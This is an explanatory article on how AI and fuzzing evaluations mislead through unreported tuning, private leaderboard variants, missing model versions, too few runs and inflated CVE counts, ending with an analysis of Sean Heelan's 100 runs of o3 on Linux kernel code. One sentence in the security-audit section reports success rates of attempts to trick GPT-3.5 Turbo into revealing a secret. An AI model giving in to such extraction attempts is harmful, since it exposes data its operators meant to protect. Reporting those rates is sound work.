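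Suppose a team tries five configurations of a bug-finding agent, which solve 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 40% of the tuning tasks. For a team with time to try only two (n = 2), the chance that the best score is 40% is 1 − (4/5)², or 9/25. The chance that it is 25% is (4/5)² − (3/5)², or 7/25, and the chances for 20%, 15% and 10% are 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25. The expected best score, weighting each score by its chance, is 27.6%. A reader who saw only the 40% would not know that the configurations solve 22% of the tasks on average, or that a team with time for two should expect a best score of about 28%.

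Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased, found that it tends to come out too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. The bias arises because the formula allows the same configuration to be drawn twice. Averaging the best score over every set of n different configurations removes it. The two methods give these results for the example:

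| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in *Show Your Work* | 22.0% | 27.6% | 30.9% | 33.1% | 34.6% |
| Average over sets of different configurations | 22.0% | 29.0% | 33.5% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

Pass@k is the special case of this calculation in which each trial scores 0 or 1. The first row's formula then becomes the biased shortcut, and the second row's becomes the estimator Chen and colleagues used.

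Dodge and colleagues found that which method performs best often depends on the budget. They tried 50 random configurations each of a simple text classifier (logistic regression) and a neural network. The simple classifier had the higher expected score for budgets of up to ten configurations, and the neural network had the higher score for larger budgets. They also compared three ways to represent words. One was best for budgets under two hours, another for budgets between about six hours and a day, and the third for budgets of around ten days.

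They also used the curves to estimate how much unreported tuning went into published scores. For one well-known question-answering model, a random search would need about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before its expected best score matched the published one. The original paper mentioned no such search. Its authors may have reached the score faster by tuning by hand, so the 18 days indicate only how long a newcomer would need.

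Few papers gave readers enough information to draw a budget curve. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best-performing hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% gave the range searched.

The method has limits for AI agents. The formula assumes that the team drew its configurations at random, but people who build scaffolds usually adjust them by hand after each failure. Later configurations then tend to be better than earlier ones, and the curve no longer predicts what another team would get. The method also doesn't remove the luck from the winning score, so the winning configuration still has to be tested on a fresh set of tasks. And it covers only the configurations that the team reports having tried.

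### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena did not require developers to disclose the models they tested privately. Visitors to the site type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and counted the models that developers were testing under private names. It found 10 from Google, none from academic laboratories and 27 from Meta, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks.

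The researchers could not see the private models' scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise, but four other models ranked between the two copies. A developer who can publish only the higher score therefore ranks higher without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

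The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after suspecting that the site was showing their model to too few users. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

LMArena's operators first replied on social media that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that this missed the main complaint, because a developer could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. The operators said in a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that all developers may test several variants, and that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as users keep voting on the released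 model. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they also disputed that submitting more variants automatically gives an advantage.

The operators are right that fresh votes help, for the same reason that METR tells evaluators to score on tasks they did not use for tuning. But fresh votes remove all the bias only if the site discards the earlier ones. If it pooled 2,000 votes from the testing period with 2,000 new ones, about half of the score inflation due to luck would remain. Fresh votes also do not stop a developer from using private tests to find the variant that Arena voters like best, which may not be the most capable. A developer who tested exactly ten variants would escape the provisional label. The promise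 also does not cover disclosing how many variants each developer tried.

### What published papers leave out

Outsiders can sometimes count the hidden trials behind a leaderboard, but auditors of ordinary papers can only check what the papers report. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) did a very large audit of this kind in *Frontier Lag*. They searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and used a language model to pick out 18,574 that tested named language models, in fields including medicine, law, coding and education. They obtained the full text of 4,766.

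Only 18.4% of those full texts gave the date of the test, and 5% of coding papers did. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Among papers that tested such models, 21.2% reported whether this mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. This rate rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

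Missing test dates weakened the audit's main result, a median lag of 10.45 points between the tested models and the best ones available at the time. The lag is measured on a capability index published by Epoch AI, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median lag was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the audit cannot show whether a better model, or a fully described setup, would have changed any paper's conclusion.

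Gringras and Salahshoor also preregistered their audit. They reported that one of their three main predictions, that papers with negative conclusions would test models that lagged further behind, had failed. They also disclosed that they had replaced the language model named in their plan with a cheaper one. Preregistration did not make the test of another main prediction informative because, as they point out, that prediction was bound to succeed. They predicted that tested models would trail a stronger model from the same family, but their analysis included only papers for which a stronger model existed.

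Security papers have similar gaps. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined all 72 papers that relied on language models at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine common flaws, then discussed their disagreements. Every paper had at least one flaw. The most common was failing to identify the exact model, for example by writing "GPT-4" without a version. This affected 73.6% of the papers throughout and another 12.5% in part, and none of them discussed the problem. Papers on detecting and repairing vulnerabilities had the most flaws on average.

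Evertz and colleagues tested how much a missing version number can affect results. They reran a published method for detecting hateful posts, whose original paper had named its model only as GPT-4, with three versions that fitted or resembled that description. One version caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%. In a different test, attempts to trick a model into revealing a secret succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against a later one.

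Another flaw, which directly affects bug-finding, is that some models could process only 512 tokens at a time. Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one such model. About half of the vulnerable functions in three popular datasets are longer than that, so the model may never have received the faulty line. This problem has faded now that models can process far more text, but it shows how a test can fail a model on code it never received.

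The audit was less conclusive on data leakage, where a model's training data includes the test answers. Evertz and colleagues judged that more than half of the papers had or probably had this problem, in many cases only because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. When they asked seven models to complete 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from one such dataset, no model reproduced any of them. This doesn't rule out leakage, because training data can improve a model's results even if the model can't reproduce it, but it shows that an auditor can mark a risk as likely without knowing whether it occurred. Reviewers also agreed only moderately in their first assessments. The audit doesn't establish how many of the 72 papers reached a wrong conclusion.

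### Running published experiments again

An audit of disclosure shows whether another team could repeat a study, but the team has to rerun it to find out what happens. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) began with 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to provide complete code and data, but only five of the 18 could be run. Missing files, unspecified software versions and models that OpenAI had since withdrawn accounted for many of the failures.

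The team repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, stopping sooner if the runs had cost about $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of the new ones. It partly reproduced two of the studies and could not reproduce the other three. One paper had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. In 15 new runs, the rate never exceeded 56%.

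That does not prove the original figure wrong. The paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one and rebuild the software environment. They chose not to ask the original authors for help, which makes the test more independent but probably lowers the success rate, given the gap between 85% and 4% in the earlier study of 255 papers. Five studies of one company's models are also too few to estimate how often such research can be reproduced.

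One of the two partial successes was a study of whether GPT-3.5 could detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. About two-thirds of its published figures fell within the new ranges, but some of those ranges were very wide. For one prompt, precision (the share of reported vulnerabilities that were real) varied from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs, so almost any published figure would have counted as reproduced. The original researchers had run their experiments twice, which is more than many teams do, but two runs are far too few to reveal that much variation.

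The reruns also cast doubt on badges, a popular form of certification. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, lets conferences award them to papers whose code and data pass a review. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the papers with a "reusable" badge had code that was incomplete, did not work or lacked adequate instructions. Some of that code may have worked when reviewers awarded the badge a year earlier.

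Results from models that anyone can download should be easier to reproduce, since no company can withdraw or alter the models. Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026), in *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, tested this on a well-known system for detecting vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG searches a collection of past flaws for ones that resemble the code it is checking, then gives them to a language model as hints. Its test has 586 pairs of Linux kernel functions, each with a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The system scores a point only if it judges both correctly, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

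The original study used two downloadable models and two commercial ones. With the downloadable Qwen2.5-Coder, the rerun averaged 26% over three runs, the same as the published score. With the much larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the score fell from 30% to 22%. This second result is weaker evidence because the team reported only one run, and the score excludes 21 of the longer pairs, which needed more memory than eight high-end processors had.

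Qwen did somewhat better than guessing, even though it judged both functions correctly in only 26% of pairs. A coin toss would get both right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. Qwen judged 59% of functions correctly on average, which implies that it got both wrong in only about 8% of pairs. In the remaining two-thirds, it gave the same verdict on both versions, so it usually couldn't tell a flaw from its repair. Publishing only the 26% or only the 59% would have been misleading.

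Kaniewski and colleagues also tried 13 other downloadable models, none of which scored above 29%. They concluded that newer and larger models barely help. Their evidence supports this only for the models they tried, which were all small enough to run on their own hardware, and only within a system that shows the model one function at a time. They left out models that did not reliably answer in the required format, although such models might have been good at finding flaws. They did not rerun the commercial models, so the original study's best result, 32% with GPT-4o, remains unchecked.

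### What a checklist can catch

A checklist works best when authors would otherwise forget to report something. Authors who leave out the model version usually have nothing to hide, and one line in a form would have fixed this omission, the most common flaw in the security papers. A checklist also helps when readers can easily verify the answer, as with a link to code. The increase in shared code at NeurIPS suggests that authors will meet such a request even when nobody enforces it.

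A checklist works much less well when its answers take effort to verify, as the broken code behind the "reusable" badges shows. Like any disclosure after the fact, it also can't show whether the authors chose their stopping or scoring rule after seeing the results.

The number of configurations tried is the hardest item. An author may count the final week's experiments but forget the previous month's, or may deliberately report a false number. Outsiders could count Meta's private variants only because the public was using those models on someone else's website. When an evaluator tests a bug-finding agent on its own machines, there is no such public record, so readers must trust its count unless another party holds a log of the runs or the evaluator published a plan before starting them.

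## Fuzzing research: preregistration in a field that finds software bugs

Fuzzing is an older automatic way to find software bugs, and it does much the same job as AI bug-finders. Since 2022, some fuzzing researchers have published their plans before running their main experiments. The field has also had detailed testing guidelines since 2018, so it offers evidence on both approaches.

A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program and records the ones that make it crash. Most fuzzers start from a few sample inputs, called seeds, and make random changes to them. If a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and makes more changes to it. Researchers call the amount of code reached "coverage". The best-known fuzzer, AFL, has found hundreds of bugs in popular programs, and volunteers maintain a successor called AFL++.

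Tests of fuzzers and of AI models share several problems. Two runs with identical settings give different results, a longer run can change which tool looks better, and researchers promote new tools by the number of bugs the tools found.

### How weak tests mislead

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems with the experiments in every one. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with a newer variant, AFLFast, to see whether such problems could lead to wrong conclusions.

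Nearly three-fifths of the papers seemed to compare single runs. In single runs on a program called nm, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast found about 800. But over 30 runs of each, the medians were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast.

Eleven papers stopped their runs after less than five or six hours. When Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast on nm from a sample file, AFL had a statistically significant lead after 6 hours, but AFLFast was ahead after 24. The starting file, or seed, also mattered. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes in nm from an empty file, but only 24 from a small sample file, where AFL found 23.

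The largest error came from counting crashes instead of bugs. One bug can crash a program in thousands of ways, so fuzzers use rules of thumb to group crashes. AFL calls a crash "unique" if the input took a new route through the code. To test this rule, Klees and colleagues applied all the later fixes to a program called cxxfilt and recorded which fix stopped each crash. Nine fixes stopped all 57,142 "unique" crashes. Another common rule, which groups crashes by the functions running at the time, still counted each bug about 46 times in a typical run. It also sometimes grouped different bugs together, which could hide a discovery. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs.

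Klees and colleagues recommended running each fuzzer many times, for at least 24 hours per run, with several sets of seeds, and applying a statistical test to the results. They also advised counting known bugs where possible. Trail of Bits, a security company, turned the advice into a ten-point checklist, *How to Spot Good Fuzzing Research*, with a minimum of 30 runs.

### Which advice researchers followed

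Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, checked whether researchers had followed this advice. They found 289 fuzzing papers from seven leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and reviewed a random 150 in detail.

Researchers had mostly followed the advice on running time. They ran at least one experiment for 24 hours in 56% of the papers and used runs shorter than 23 hours in only 27%. They had mostly ignored the advice on statistics, with 63% of papers using no statistical test, 73% giving no measure of uncertainty, and 55% using fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. The wording may partly explain the difference, because Klees and colleagues gave an exact running time but asked only for "a sufficient number of trials", which researchers took to mean anything from three to 20.

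A statistical test is of little use with so few runs. Nearly every paper with a test used the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses only the ranks of the results. Three runs each of two fuzzers give six results, and there are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to assign three of the six ranks to the first fuzzer. If the fuzzers are equally good, all 20 are equally likely. In two of them, every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Three runs each can therefore never produce a significant result at the usual 0.05 level. Four runs each can, but only if the two sets of results don't overlap, which gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, and more if the difference between the fuzzers is small.

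### Inflated counts of vulnerabilities

Many researchers also report how many CVEs (public identifiers for reported vulnerabilities) they received for bugs their fuzzer found. Of the 150 papers, 59 claimed 662 CVEs in total. Schloegel and colleagues traced the 339 claimed in a random sample of 35 of those papers.

| Status of the CVE | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fixed or acknowledged the flaw | 145 | 43% |
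| Details still not public | 88 | 26% |
| Developers ignored the report | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid, such as a duplicate or not a bug | 37 | 11% |

Some of the 88 unpublished flaws may be real, so the share of sound CVEs could be as high as 69%. An ignored report may also describe a real bug, but the bug often matters little. In 14 cases, the software had hardly any users or its developers had abandoned it years earlier.

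The doubtful CVEs came from about half of the papers. Eighteen of the 35 papers claimed an average of about four CVEs each, all of which developers had fixed. The other 17 claimed an average of 16 each, and developers had fixed or acknowledged fewer than a third of those.

Peer reviewers could rarely catch this, because authors usually hide CVE numbers to keep their submissions anonymous. Schloegel and colleagues suggest that researchers report bugs anonymously, so that reviewers can read the reports. They also suggest leaving CVE requests to the program's maintainers. AI developers who announce a count of vulnerabilities could similarly state how many the maintainers have confirmed.

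### Eight attempts to reproduce published results

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce parts of eight papers that each introduced a new fuzzer. They could not fully confirm any paper's claims, and the reason was different each time.

| Fuzzer | Problem | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | The researchers lowered a memory limit in one target without mentioning it in the paper | The claimed crashes appeared only with the lower limit |
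| SoFi | Part of the code was never released | Developers had rejected all seven vulnerabilities claimed in major browser engines |
| DARWIN | No comparison isolated the new idea | Replacing the idea with random choices made no significant difference |
| FuzzJIT | The rival fuzzer was probably an outdated version | Coverage was 2–12% below the rival's, not 16–33% above it |
| EcoFuzz | The paper used an unusual measure of success | On the standard measure, it mostly did worse than older fuzzers |
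| PolyFuzz | The fuzzers seemed to start from different seeds | PolyFuzz's seeds covered 814 branches of the code before fuzzing began, its rival's 218 |
| Firm-AFL | Instructions and settings files were missing | Only 8 of 11 targets ran on both the new fuzzer and its baseline |
| FishFuzz | The method of measuring coverage favoured the new fuzzer | On one program, its lead fell from 8.4% to 1.7% with a neutral method |

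These eight failures do not give a failure rate for the field, because Schloegel and colleagues chose papers whose experiments had caught their attention. Some of the findings are also uncertain. For example, PolyFuzz's developers replied that they had given every fuzzer the same seeds but had not kept the files.

Full disclosure would have revealed MemLock's memory limit and PolyFuzz's seeds. Reviewers of a preregistered plan could have asked, while there was still time, for the comparison missing from DARWIN or the standard measure missing from EcoFuzz. FishFuzz's measurement error would have been harder to spot in a plan or a paper, and Schloegel and colleagues found it by studying the code.

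In artifact evaluation, reviewers inspect a paper's code and can award it a badge. Of the 289 papers, 74% had public code but only 23% had earned a badge, partly because many conferences had only recently introduced these reviews. Five of the eight papers in the table had badges. Most badges certify that the code is available or that it runs, and reviewers can award them without confirming the published results. Two of the conferences also offered to reproduce the results, and 16 of 57 eligible papers passed.

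Fuzzer maintainers have made little use of this research. *SoK: A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) covers 405 papers published between 2018 and 2024, 60 of which extended AFL or AFL++. The maintainers had adopted few of these extensions, mainly because the results could not be reproduced, the code depended on complicated outside software, or the practical benefit was small.

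The same study used 645,000 hours of processor time to test successive versions of AFL++ and found that gains in coverage had largely stalled. Schiller (2026), whose dissertation covers this work, adds that performance sometimes got worse over the six years of releases. Weak research may be only part of the explanation, because the test programs may have little reachable code left to cover, and a fuzzer can get better at finding bugs without covering more code.

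### The FUZZING workshop's two stages

In 2022, four researchers from universities, a research institute and Google started FUZZING, a workshop that accepts registered reports. They run it with the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (TOSEM). Their introduction to the Internet Society's *Proceedings of FUZZING 2022* describes the process.

The two stages are the same as in psychology's registered reports, with a workshop added to Stage 1. At least three reviewers judge whether the idea is new and important and whether the method is sound and repeatable, but not how strong any early results look. Researchers whose drafts are accepted present them at the workshop, revise them and submit them to TOSEM, where the organisers try to assign the same reviewers. The drafts receive in-principle acceptance once these reviewers approve the changes.

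Stage 2 adds an artifact committee, which examines the code and data while the reviewers compare the full paper with the plan. The committee may find errors that would not be visible in a written description.

The workshop accepted seven of nine submissions in 2022. The bibliography site researchr lists seven registered reports in *fuzzing 2023* and nine in *fuzzing 2024*, and the workshop accepted eight in 2026. Stage 1 can take only about five weeks. According to the NDSS Symposium's *Call for Papers*, authors had to submit by 11 December 2025 and would hear back on 16 January 2026.

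The organisers of the International Fuzzing Workshop allow changes to the plan. On their *FUZZING'26* page, they describe it as the minimum experiment, to which authors can add. Authors must list and explain every change in a summary that the Stage 2 reviewers check, and they can ask permission for larger changes. This addresses the undisclosed departures from plans that were common in psychology.

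The process has two weaknesses. The organisers expect authors to show that the study is feasible by including preliminary results from small experiments. Authors have then seen some data before they settle the plan, and may have chosen targets or measures that already looked promising. They can also abandon a study if its results disappoint them. If they miss the final deadline without an extension, they lose the promise of publication but can submit the paper elsewhere. Publishing the Stage 1 draft was optional in 2026, so there might be little public record of an abandoned plan.

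### What became of the first reports

At least three of the seven reports from the April 2022 workshop became TOSEM papers. *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (2023), a study of AFL's untested design choices, appeared after 11 months. The other two took about 12 and 17 months, and both had mostly negative results.

*Fine-Grained Coverage-Based Fuzzing* (Wu, Nongpoh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fuzzers would find more bugs if they tracked smaller differences in a program's behaviour. A fuzzer normally keeps an input only if it reaches a new branch of the code. If a programmer mistakenly wrote "50 or more" instead of "more than 50" in a temperature check, an input of exactly 50 would reveal the mistake, but a fuzzer that had already tried 60 would discard it because both inputs take the same branch. Wu and colleagues added extra branches to 12 programs so that fuzzers would keep such inputs,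 then used two and a half years of processor time to compare the original and altered versions. The change usually made no difference or made the fuzzers worse, partly because it slowed them down. Wu and colleagues recommended against using it in general.

*DatAFLow* (Herrera, Payer and Hosking, 2023) presents a fuzzer that tracks how a program stores and uses data instead of which branches it takes. Established fuzzers generally outperformed it because this tracking made runs require about ten times as much computation, but it found some bugs that they missed.

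Each team reported that its idea had mostly failed, a result that would probably have been harder to publish if reviewers had seen it first. But three papers are too few to estimate how often registered fuzzing studies report negative results. The organisers' 2026 page lists the accepted drafts but not what became of earlier ones, so readers can't tell whether the missing studies are delayed, abandoned or published elsewhere.

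Registration also did not guarantee a good choice of test programs. Wu and colleagues took some of theirs from a benchmark called LAVA-M. Schloegel and colleagues report that researchers now consider LAVA-M flawed because its artificial bugs are too easy to find.

The artifact reviews also took time. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues (2023) published a separate report on the AFL study's code, settings and results in the same year as the paper. The equivalent report for Wu and colleagues' study appeared in June 2024, more than a year after the AFL report.

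### A registered report on coverage measurement

FuzzBench is a Google service that compares fuzzers by their coverage on a fixed set of programs. *The Things That Count*, a report by Holl, Weiß and Borgolte from the 2026 workshop, sets out a detailed plan to test whether FuzzBench's measurements are accurate.

They had found two errors by chance. In SQLite, a database program, the measuring tool reported that one branch had run about 18 billion billion times. To save time, the tool counts how often the program reaches a decision and how often it takes one side, then subtracts to get the count for the other side. Two parts of SQLite running at once had made the counts inaccurate, so the tool calculated 1,534 − 1,535 = −1. Its counters cannot hold negative numbers, so −1 became 2^64 − 1. The tool can therefore mark a branch that never ran as covered.

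The other error involved HarfBuzz, a program that arranges text for display. Its test setup simulates memory failures at points that depend on all the earlier inputs. FuzzBench replays a fuzzer's saved inputs in a different order from the original run, so the coverage it reports can differ from the coverage in that run.

Holl and colleagues ask what other errors exist, how large their effects are, and whether they could have changed the rankings in earlier studies. They commit to running four widely used fuzzers on all 23 FuzzBench programs for 24 hours, ten times each, which would take 22,080 hours, or two and a half years, on a single processor core. They will then measure coverage with and without a fix for each error, repeat each measurement ten times, and finally apply all the fixes together. For their preliminary tests, they name the exact revision of FuzzBench and of the measuring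 software.

Those preliminary tests covered three programs. On HarfBuzz, the fuzzer LibAFL led AFL++ by 11,073 branches to 10,920 under FuzzBench's usual counting rule, which merges similar copies of a function. When Holl and colleagues counted each copy separately, AFL++ led by 21,044 to 21,042.5. That 1.5-branch gap is effectively a tie, so the result shows only that the counting rule can change which of two closely matched fuzzers ranks first.

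The plan prevents Holl and colleagues from quietly dropping programs on which the errors turn out not to matter. It is looser on analysis, since it specifies neither a statistical test nor how large an effect on past rankings must be to count. Holl and colleagues could still make those choices after seeing the results.

### What carries over to AI models

Most of the advice on testing fuzzers also applies to AI bug-finders. Evaluators can run each configuration many times, count distinct confirmed bugs instead of crashes, and give competing tools the same starting information. A team that credits a new scaffold component with finding more bugs could also replace that component with something trivial and rerun the test, as Schloegel and colleagues did with DARWIN.

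Counting known bugs is riskier with AI models than with fuzzers, because a model's training data may include the answers. Evaluators can avoid this by using bugs published after the model's training ended, though there will be fewer of them.

Repetition may also cost more. With the $10 cap per task that Shi and colleagues used in CyberGym-E2E, 30 runs of 100 tasks could cost up to $30,000 for a single configuration. The three known papers took 11 to 17 months to go through the full journal process, which is probably too slow for a test that informs a model's release. A five-week review of the plan alone would be more practical.

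The hardest difference to deal with is that researchers can keep a fuzzer unchanged. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) ran AFL++ version 5.01a inside Docker containers, which package software with everything it needs to run, so another team could install the same version years later. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can change or withdraw it, as Angermeir and colleagues found when they tried to rerun published studies. This could happen between the two stages of a registered report, so a plan for testing a hosted model should specify what the evaluators will do if the company withdraws it. They should also save every input that triggers a crash, because other teams can run those inputs on the same version of the target program without the model.

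## One researcher's 100 runs of OpenAI's o3 on Linux kernel code

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan announced that OpenAI's o3 model had found a zero-day vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In his blog post, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, he also published his prompt, the code the model read and the number of failed runs, although no journal or employer had asked him to. The result has since been surpassed, with an OpenAI system validating 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities in one run in 2026, but Heelan's test still shows unusually clearly what readers can learn from voluntary disclosure and what it leaves out.

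### The set-up

Heelan had been searching by hand for bugs in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. When OpenAI released o3, he used the bugs he had already found as a quick test. The post gives detailed results for one of them, a use-after-free flaw in the login code, in which the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Heelan considered it a fair challenge because it isn't trivial but he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

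NIST's *CVE-2025-37778 Detail* (2025) dates the public record of this flaw to 1 May 2025, about two weeks after o3's release, so o3 can't have learned the answer from that record. That possibility is a concern for many benchmarks built from old bugs.

Heelan wanted to imitate an automated tool that would give a model the code for one SMB command at a time. He took the code for the "session setup" command, followed its function calls three levels down, and added the code that receives requests and closes connections, for a total of about 3,300 lines. He chose three levels because that was the depth needed to include everything relevant to the bug, but a tool searching for unknown bugs could not set the depth this way.

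Heelan also guided the model with his prompt. In the instructions he published as *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he told it to look for use-after-free bugs and said that reporting nothing was better than reporting a false positive. A second file, *ksmbd_explainer.prompt*, described ksmbd's two components and specified which one to trust. He compared writing the prompt to "saying a prayer" and had not tested whether the wording made any difference.

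Heelan used no scaffold. In each run, the model read the text and wrote one answer, with no tools and no way to run the code. He made 100 runs each with o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. He later gave o3 a larger body of code for another 100 runs.

| Model and code | Runs | Found the known bug | Reported no bug | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 100 | 8 | 66 | 28 |
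| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 100 | 3 | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 100 | 0 | Not given | Not given |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 100 | 1 | Not given | Not given |

The counts in the first row add up to 102, not 100. Heelan writes of 66 "runs" but 28 "reports", so a run or two may have produced more than one report, or he may have miscounted. The full set of outputs would show which, but the file list on Shenlong's *CVE-2025-37899 PoC* page, a copy of Heelan's repository, shows only one sample answer each from o3 and Sonnet 3.7. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because either way between 22% and 24% of o3's bug reports were correct, and someone had to read three or four false ones for each correct one.

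The missing false-positive counts for the Claude models matter more. Sonnet 3.7's three finds might have come with five false reports or with ninety, and the model would be far more useful with five.

### What 8, 3 and 0 out of 100 can show

Each count gives an estimate of an underlying success rate, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with that count. The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors fails for counts this small. It gives a range of −0.3% to 6.3% for 3 out of 100, and 0% to 0% for 0 out of 100, which would mean that 100 failures prove success is impossible.

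An exact method works directly from the probabilities. Take Sonnet 3.5, which never found the bug. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so the upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 3.6%.

A count above zero needs two such calculations. For o3's 8 finds, the upper limit is the rate at which 8 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

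Σ C(100, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(100 − i) = 0.025, summed from i = 0 to 8.

The upper limit is 15.2%. The lower limit is 3.5%, the rate at which 8 or more successes in 100 runs would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Finds in 100 runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (o3) | 8% | 3.5% to 15.2% |
| 3 (Sonnet 3.7) | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 0 (Sonnet 3.5) | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 (o3, larger code) | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |

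Fisher's exact test is a better guide to whether two models differ than checking whether their intervals overlap. If the 11 finds by o3 and Sonnet 3.7 were divided at random between two groups of 100 runs, a split at least as uneven as the actual 8 to 3 would occur 21% of the time, so luck could easily explain o3's lead. The 8 to 0 split between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 would occur only 0.7% of the time, even though their intervals slightly overlap. For the 3 to 0 split between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 3.5, the probability is 25%.

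The data therefore support only one of the three pairwise rankings, that o3 was better than Sonnet 3.5 at finding this bug with this prompt. Heelan wrote that o3 showed a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7. That matches the raw counts, but an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.7 to nearly 10, so o3 could have been slightly worse or far better. If the true rates were 8% and 3%, a test would need roughly 350 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

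A hundred runs was still a lot. Many of the fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed used fewer than ten, and with ten runs each, all three models might well have scored zero. But more runs would only have made the estimated success rate on this one bug more precise. To measure how well o3 does on kernel bugs in general, Heelan would have needed to test it on more bugs.

### The larger test and the new bug

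Heelan next gave o3 the code for all the SMB commands at once, about 12,000 lines, to see whether a simple tool could hand the model whole files. o3 found the known bug in 1 of 100 runs, which he called a clear drop from the earlier 8. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 3.5%, so the drop is probably real, though the evidence is weaker than for o3's lead over Sonnet 3.5.

While reading the other answers, he came across a report of a bug he had not known about, CVE-2025-37899, which is a use-after-free in the code that logs a user off. He also realised from the report that the repair he had proposed for the known bug was inadequate, because two connections can share a session. When he went back to the first set of results, he saw that o3 had recognised this problem in some answers and missed it in others, but he did not count how many.

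As the headline says, o3 found a zero-day in the Linux kernel, and NIST's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* records that developers have since fixed the flaw. But Heelan's post never states how many of the 100 runs reported the new bug, so readers can't tell from the post or the headline how often o3 would find such a flaw.

Readers supplied the missing figure themselves. Willison wrote that o3 found the new bug in 1 of the 100 runs, which is the figure Heelan gave for the known bug. A Telegram post, copied into a vulnerability database by GCVE (2025), put the rate at about 1 in 50. That rate probably comes from Heelan's unexplained remark that the signal-to-noise ratio was about 1:50. He may have meant that two of the 100 runs contained a real bug, one known and one new. If so, Willison's figure is right, but Heelan did not confirm this in his post.

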